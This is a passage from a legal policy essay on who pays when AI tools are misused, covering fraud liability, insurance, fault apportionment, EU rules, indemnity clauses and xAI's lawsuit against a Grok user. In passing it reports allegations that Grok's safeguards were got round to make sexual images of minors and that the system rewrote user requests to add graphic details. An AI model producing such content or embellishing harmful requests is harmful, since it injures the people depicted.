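American liability law also reaches only some of the companies that publish weights. Several of the best open models come from China, and an American victim may be no more able to collect from a developer with no assets in the United States than from the fraudster. Strict liability in the United States could therefore lead to fewer American open models without making open models much harder for criminals to get. The exception is an American model that can do something no foreign open model can do yet.

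### Large and small developers

The usual prediction is that liability favours large companies, and safeguards do have fixed costs. Suppose a competitor has a tenth of the first developer's users and causes a tenth of the harm, but each level of safeguards costs it the same. Without safeguards, its users cause $10 million of harm. Basic safeguards would cost $10 million and reduce that harm by only $5 million. The competitor shouldn't buy them, and a sensible duty of care, which weighs cost against benefit, wouldn't require it to. A court that copied the large company's standard would require too much. If small developers can rent safeguards from a larger company, the argument from fixed costs is much weaker.

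Shavell's work suggests that small companies can also have an unfair *advantage*. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that costs $1 billion, and that safeguards costing $2 million would reduce the chance to 0.2%. The safeguards would save society $8 million a year in expected losses. But a start-up with $10 million can lose only $10 million, so they would reduce its expected payments by just $80,000 a year. It won't buy them, and it can undercut a larger competitor that does.

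In this example, a company would need assets of $250 million before strict liability made the safeguards worth buying. Under a duty of care it would need only $200 million, because buying them would remove its liability entirely, not just make a claim less likely. In Shavell's model, too, negligence works at somewhat lower levels of wealth than strict liability. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money instead of effort, as most AI safeguards do. Neither rule has much effect on a company with almost no assets.

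Laws that apply only to the largest developers are meant to spare newcomers. In Zennyo's model, this approach can backfire because rules aimed only at established platforms may deter others from entering. The model concerns goods that shoppers buy for themselves, so the result may not hold for AI misuse, where a developer's customers gain little when the developer protects strangers.

### Insurance

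Insurance could partly solve the problem of companies that can't pay damages, but those companies have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses he would never have borne. A start-up would make the same calculation, so legislators who want start-ups insured would have to make insurance compulsory.

Whether compulsory insurance makes companies safer depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a company is. Shavell shows that if they can, they will charge careless companies more, and even a company with few assets will take proper care. If they can't, a company may take less care than it would uninsured, because it no longer risks even its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets can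 shut out some that ought to be allowed to operate.

An AI insurer could check whether a developer verifies customers' identities, and could commission attacks on the model like those FAR.AI carried out. It would have more trouble telling how carefully reviewers read flagged conversations, or whether a manager overruled them. It would therefore charge less to developers whose safeguards are easy to test, which may not be the safeguards that stop the most fraud.

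Insurers also dislike losses that happen at the same time. Lichtman and Posner noted that insurers refused to offer substantial cover against computer viruses for this reason. A new way to get past a popular model's safeguards could produce thousands of claims within a week. Insurers could probably cover scattered frauds like the one against the pensioner, but they would want a low limit on what they paid for a single widespread attack, which is the loss a small developer would most need covered.

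## How the loss is divided among wrongdoer, deployer and developer

If the pensioner wins her case against the developer, the court still has to decide how much of her $50,000 the developer must pay. The fraudster lied to her and the small company supplied the assistant that made the call, so a jury may hold all three responsible. Juries in most American states assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose this jury assigns 70% to the fraudster, 20% to the developer and 10% to the small company.

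If everyone could pay, the fraudster would owe $35,000, the developer $10,000 and the small company $5,000. But the fraudster has no money, and states disagree about who should bear his share.

### When the fraudster can't pay

Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. The pensioner gets $10,000 from the developer and $5,000 from the small company, and she never receives the other $35,000.

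Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full $50,000 from any one of them, and she would naturally choose the developer. The developer could then claim at least $5,000 back from the small company. Its claim against the fraudster would be worth nothing.

*Reallocation* is a compromise in which the court starts with separate shares and, if one party can't pay, divides that party's share among the others in proportion to their own. The developer's 20% is twice the small company's 10%, so the developer takes on two-thirds of the missing $35,000 and pays about $33,300 in all. The small company pays about $16,700. If the jury had also blamed the pensioner a little for trusting the caller, she would usually bear part of the missing share too.

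States mix these rules. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as stolen savings, but limits each defendant's liability for pain and distress to its own share. Texas generally makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if the jury assigns it more than half of the responsibility. If both states allowed the pensioner's claim, the same developer could owe her $50,000 in California and $10,000 in Texas.

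The choice of rule matters most when a developer is liable for carelessness. Companies that deliberately join in a wrong are generally liable for the whole loss, even in some states that otherwise use several liability. A vicariously liable business owes whatever the wrongdoer owes.

### Failing to guard against a crime

Dividing liability by percentage is awkward when one party was careless and another committed a crime, because almost any crime looks worse than almost any carelessness. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a solution in 2000, in a volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* written in response to the spread of percentage-based systems. The Institute's Restatements are summaries of the law that judges often follow but don't have to. Under Section 14 of the volume, which covers dividing liability, someone who is liable for failing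 to protect a victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must answer for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own.

In the pensioner's case, the developer would be liable for its own 20% and the fraudster's 70%, a total of $45,000. The small company would be liable for up to $40,000 if it too had failed to guard against this kind of fraud. She could combine the two claims to recover her $50,000, but no more.

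| Rule | Most the developer may have to pay | Loss the pensioner is left with | Developer's payment if the small company has no money either | Loss the pensioner is then left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Reallocation | $33,300 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Several liability with section 14 | $45,000 | $0 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |

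Indiana's highest court rejected section 14 in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), a case about a murder at a motel. According to Justice Rucker's opinion, the owner had hired a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record and given him a master keycard. The man walked off the job after two days, and nobody took the card back or deactivated it. About a month after he was hired, he robbed and killed a guest, James Santelli. The motel had already had four armed robberies in less than four years.

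The jury put the total damages at $2,070,000. It assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, who was serving 85 years in prison, 2% to the motel's owner and 1% to Santelli himself. The owner therefore owed $41,400. The trial judge thought these percentages went against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on the division of fault. The higher court agreed, but refused to make the owner pay the murderer's share.

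The court relied on Indiana's statute, which defines fault to include intentional acts and has replaced joint and several liability with a rule that each defendant owes only its own share. The statute also bars defendants from recovering money from each other, so an owner who paid the murderer's share could not have sued him for it. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota had similar statutes and took a similar approach. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee, however, had refused to let a careless defendant reduce the damages it owed by blaming a crime it should have guarded against.

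The Kansas approach makes more sense for AI misuse. If a developer had a duty to take precautions against fraud, it is odd for the developer to owe less because the fraudster was especially wicked. With the percentages from the motel case, a developer with a 2% share would owe the pensioner $1,000. Under reallocation, the fraudster's percentage makes no difference. A developer with 2% and a small company with 1% would still split the fraudster's share two to one, and the developer would still pay about $33,300.

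Indiana does leave juries some room in dividing fault. As *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* notes, the same court had earlier upheld a verdict that assigned more fault to a careless business than to the attacker, because the attack could not have happened if the business had kept him out. The bank's letter might persuade a jury to treat the developer the same way, since the developer, like the motel's owner, had left a known means of access in the wrong hands.

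### The European rule

Under the EU's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a producer can't reduce what it owes the victim because a criminal also contributed to the damage, although the victim's own fault can reduce it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the others under national law.

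The directive doesn't cover stolen savings, but suppose the fraud left the pensioner with diagnosed depression and €12,000 in treatment costs and lost income. If she proved that a defect in the voice model was a cause, the developer would owe her all €12,000, even if a judge thought the fraudster was 70% to blame. The small company, as the maker of the finished assistant, might owe her the same sum, but she could collect it only once.

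No contract can limit what a company owes the victim, but companies can agree among themselves who finally pays. The directive helps small software firms by allowing a manufacturer that builds their software into its product to agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from them if the software proves defective. The roles are reversed in the pensioner's case, where the large company supplied the component and the small one built the product.

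If all the liable companies have gone out of business, the directive lets member states use or create compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue". A scheme funded by AI developers would fit that description, but the directive doesn't require one.

### How marketplaces pass the loss to sellers

Marketplaces usually settle the division by contract rather than leave it to a jury. They require sellers to *indemnify* them, meaning to repay whatever the marketplace loses because of the seller's goods. The merchant in *Oberdorf* had made Amazon such a promise, but Amazon could not enforce it because the merchant had vanished.

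Identity checks make sellers easier to trace. The INFORM Consumers Act, an American statute in force since 2023, requires marketplaces to collect and verify the bank account, contact details and tax number of high-volume sellers. According to the FTC, the consumer regulator that enforces the act, marketplaces must suspend sellers who give false information or none. Michigan State University's *The INFORM Consumers Act as a Brand Protection Tool* gives the threshold as 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within twelve months. The EU's Digital Services Act has no such threshold. Before a trader can sell to European consumers, a marketplace must obtain the trader's name, address, payment details and proof of identity and make best efforts to check them, although the smallest marketplaces are exempt.

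Neither law requires an AI developer to identify its users. According to Gibson Dunn's *New INFORM Consumers Act Imposes Seller Diligence and Disclosure Requirements*, the American law covers only physical goods. Both laws concern marketplace sellers, whereas the fraudster was buying a service. A comparable rule for AI could require deployers to verify customers who use risky features such as automated calling, much as banks verify people who open accounts. Such a rule might have helped the pensioner learn the fraudster's name sooner, but it would not have compensated the pensioner for the loss.

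Marketplaces can also act more directly, by keeping the seller's money. They receive the buyer's payment first, and their terms typically let them withhold it if they suspect fraud. Brand owners take advantage of this. As Judge John Kness explained in *Eicher Motors* (2025), they sue dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, list them in an attachment called Schedule A, and ask the court to freeze their marketplace accounts. The court seals the case, so the marketplaces close the listings and freeze the money before the sellers know they have been sued, according to the New York State Bar Association's *The Need for Reform in Schedule A E-Commerce Lawsuits*. The sellers must then settle, fight the case or risk losing the money by default.

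These lawsuits let plaintiffs sue sellers who would otherwise be out of reach, but they also name people who did nothing wrong. In a case reported in Chicago IP Litigation's *Preliminary injunction dissolved against 252 improperly joined defendants* (2026), eBay asked for relief for 50 of its sellers, with evidence that more than half had never sold any of the disputed products and that 25 were verified American businesses. The judge lifted the freeze on all 252 defendants because the plaintiff should not have sued them together.

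Other judges have become sceptical too. Kness refused to freeze the accounts in *Eicher Motors*, writing that these cases require courts to bend their rules in favour of plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rebuffs Asset-Freeze Bid in 'Schedule A' Patent Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a Texas judge also refused a freeze in March 2026, though he accepted that the sellers might well "take the money and run". That month, a federal appeals court found in another of these cases that the trial court had no jurisdiction over the seller, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026).

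An AI developer can't copy this method because eBay owes its sellers money, whereas a fraudster pays the developer and keeps what he steals elsewhere. A developer could ask for a deposit from new customers who want to make thousands of calls, but honest small businesses would struggle to pay one large enough to cover a $50,000 loss. The pensioner's best chance of having the money frozen is at the bank that received her transfer, if somebody acts within hours.

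### What AI contracts cover

AI developers also divide losses by contract, mostly by agreeing to cover copyright claims. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers if copyright owners sued them over a model's output, and Anthropic followed in its business terms in January 2024. The promises had exceptions, such as for customers who set out to infringe or had switched off the safety filters. This bargain is reasonable because the developer chose the training data, and a customer who innocently receives a copied paragraph has no way to recognise it.

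The customer usually bears losses from misuse. xAI's terms, quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, require users to repay the company for "any and all claims" related in any way to their use of the service. The clause expressly includes third-party claims over "harm caused by content you generate", and it makes no exception for cases where xAI was also at fault.

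Such a clause can undo a jury's division of the loss. Suppose the small company had signed one and the pensioner collected all $50,000 from the developer. The developer could then demand all of it from the small company, even though the jury had thought the developer twice as responsible. If the small company had only $20,000, it would be bankrupt and the developer would bear the remaining $30,000. The developer might not recover even the $20,000, since many American courts will make one party pay for another's carelessness only if the contract clearly requires it.

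The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability targets these clauses. Tsalidis writes that developers "routinely" shift liability to businesses with little ability to test the model or prevent harm, although the bill gives no figures. The bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable when each had contributed to harm caused by a defective model. A court would divide the loss among them by considering how much each had caused the harm and contributed to the defect, what each could know about the model's risks, and how close each was to the harm.

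Under the bill, a contract could not require anyone else in the chain to repay the developer for this liability, but a developer could still promise to cover its deployers. This one-way rule is sensible when a large developer dictates terms to a small start-up, but it is harder to defend when the deployer is a large bank that negotiated a lower price in return for taking the risk.

### xAI's lawsuit against a user

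On 14 July 2026, xAI tried to make a direct wrongdoer pay by suing Terry Harwood, a user it accuses of getting round Grok's safeguards. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026), the company wants unspecified damages and an order permanently banning him from Grok. It also relies on the indemnity clause, which would make him cover what his victims might win from the company.

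If the allegations are true, Harwood is far more to blame than anyone at xAI, and a company that has compensated his victims should be able to recover the money from him. But the lawsuit has several weaknesses as a way of paying for misuse.

An indemnity clause may fail because the user never agreed to the terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that the sign-up page for xAI's Grok had not bound a user to its terms. Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* quotes her calling the notice "notably timid in both size and color." A second judge reached the same conclusion in October about an identical page, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Those cases concerned where users could sue, not whether they had to repay xAI, but an indemnity clause in the same document would have the same problem. xAI sued Harwood in Texas, where the judge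 need not follow either ruling. In another case, xAI has pointed out that three California judges enforced a similar clause in the terms of the social network X, as KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports. Developers can fix the problem by making new users tick a box to accept the terms.

Another weakness is that there may be nothing to repay yet. Techdirt's writer found no sign that any of Harwood's victims had sued xAI. If they do, Harwood, who is 67 and faces serious criminal charges, probably could not cover a large judgment.

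A developer can also realistically sue a wrongdoer only after the police have identified him, which in most cases they haven't. xAI says that by mid-July it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and that its reports to the American clearing house for child abuse images had led to at least 244 arrests. That is fewer than one arrest for every 200 suspended accounts, and xAI is known to have sued only a couple of users.

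Whether a wrongdoer is ever held responsible may depend on the developer's help. A woman in Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11. According to Techdirt, her lawsuit alleges that xAI reported only the original photograph and did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the user's IP address. If that is true, xAI made it harder to find the person it says should be responsible.

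xAI's complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports. The company makes much the same argument in London, where Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing it over sexualised images of her. Its defence says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts." Asato replied that the company admits it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details of its own and published the results from an account it controls, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). A court that accepted her description would have good reason to give the company a larger share. It is one thing to carry out a user's request and another to make it worse.

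### Who should bear the fraudster's share

Blame is the obvious basis for dividing the loss, and most of it falls on the fraudster. That is no reason for the pensioner to bear whatever he can't pay. Someone must bear it, and if the developer and the small company were careless, blame is a reason to make them cover his share, since she is the only one left who did nothing wrong. Blame is not a reason to make the developer cover it if the developer took every reasonable precaution and is liable only because it had control and made a profit.

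The benefit each company received is a poor basis for dividing a single loss. The developer earned only about $2 from the call, and the small company presumably earned a little more. Benefit is a better reason to spread the cost of fraud across all the calls a company sells, as insurance would.

The best way to split the loss between the two companies is by how far each could have prevented the fraud. The small company could have checked the fraudster's identity and closed his account. The developer could have blocked the script, and it alone received the bank's letter. A contract that puts the whole loss on the small company gives the developer less reason to act next time.

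Several liability has the same effect on incentives. In the earlier example, a developer chooses among four levels of safeguards, and fraud costs victims $100 million a year without safeguards. If the developer paid only 20% of the harm, its total cost would be $20 million with either no safeguards or basic ones, but at least $25 million with strong safeguards, the best choice for society.

Developers resent the argument from ability to pay most, with some reason. Under joint and several liability, a rich company with 1% of the responsibility can end up paying for everything, and plaintiffs' lawyers will look for a way to assign it that 1%. A threshold like the one in Texas, which requires more than half of the responsibility, prevents this. But it would also exempt nearly every careless developer from joint and several liability, because a jury will rarely put most of the blame on a company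 when a criminal was involved. It would be fairer to leave the criminal out and compare the companies only with each other, as reallocation does when he has no money.

The developer still pays the small company's share if that company fails. But the developer chose to do business with the company and could have insisted that it carry insurance, whereas the pensioner had never heard of either of them.
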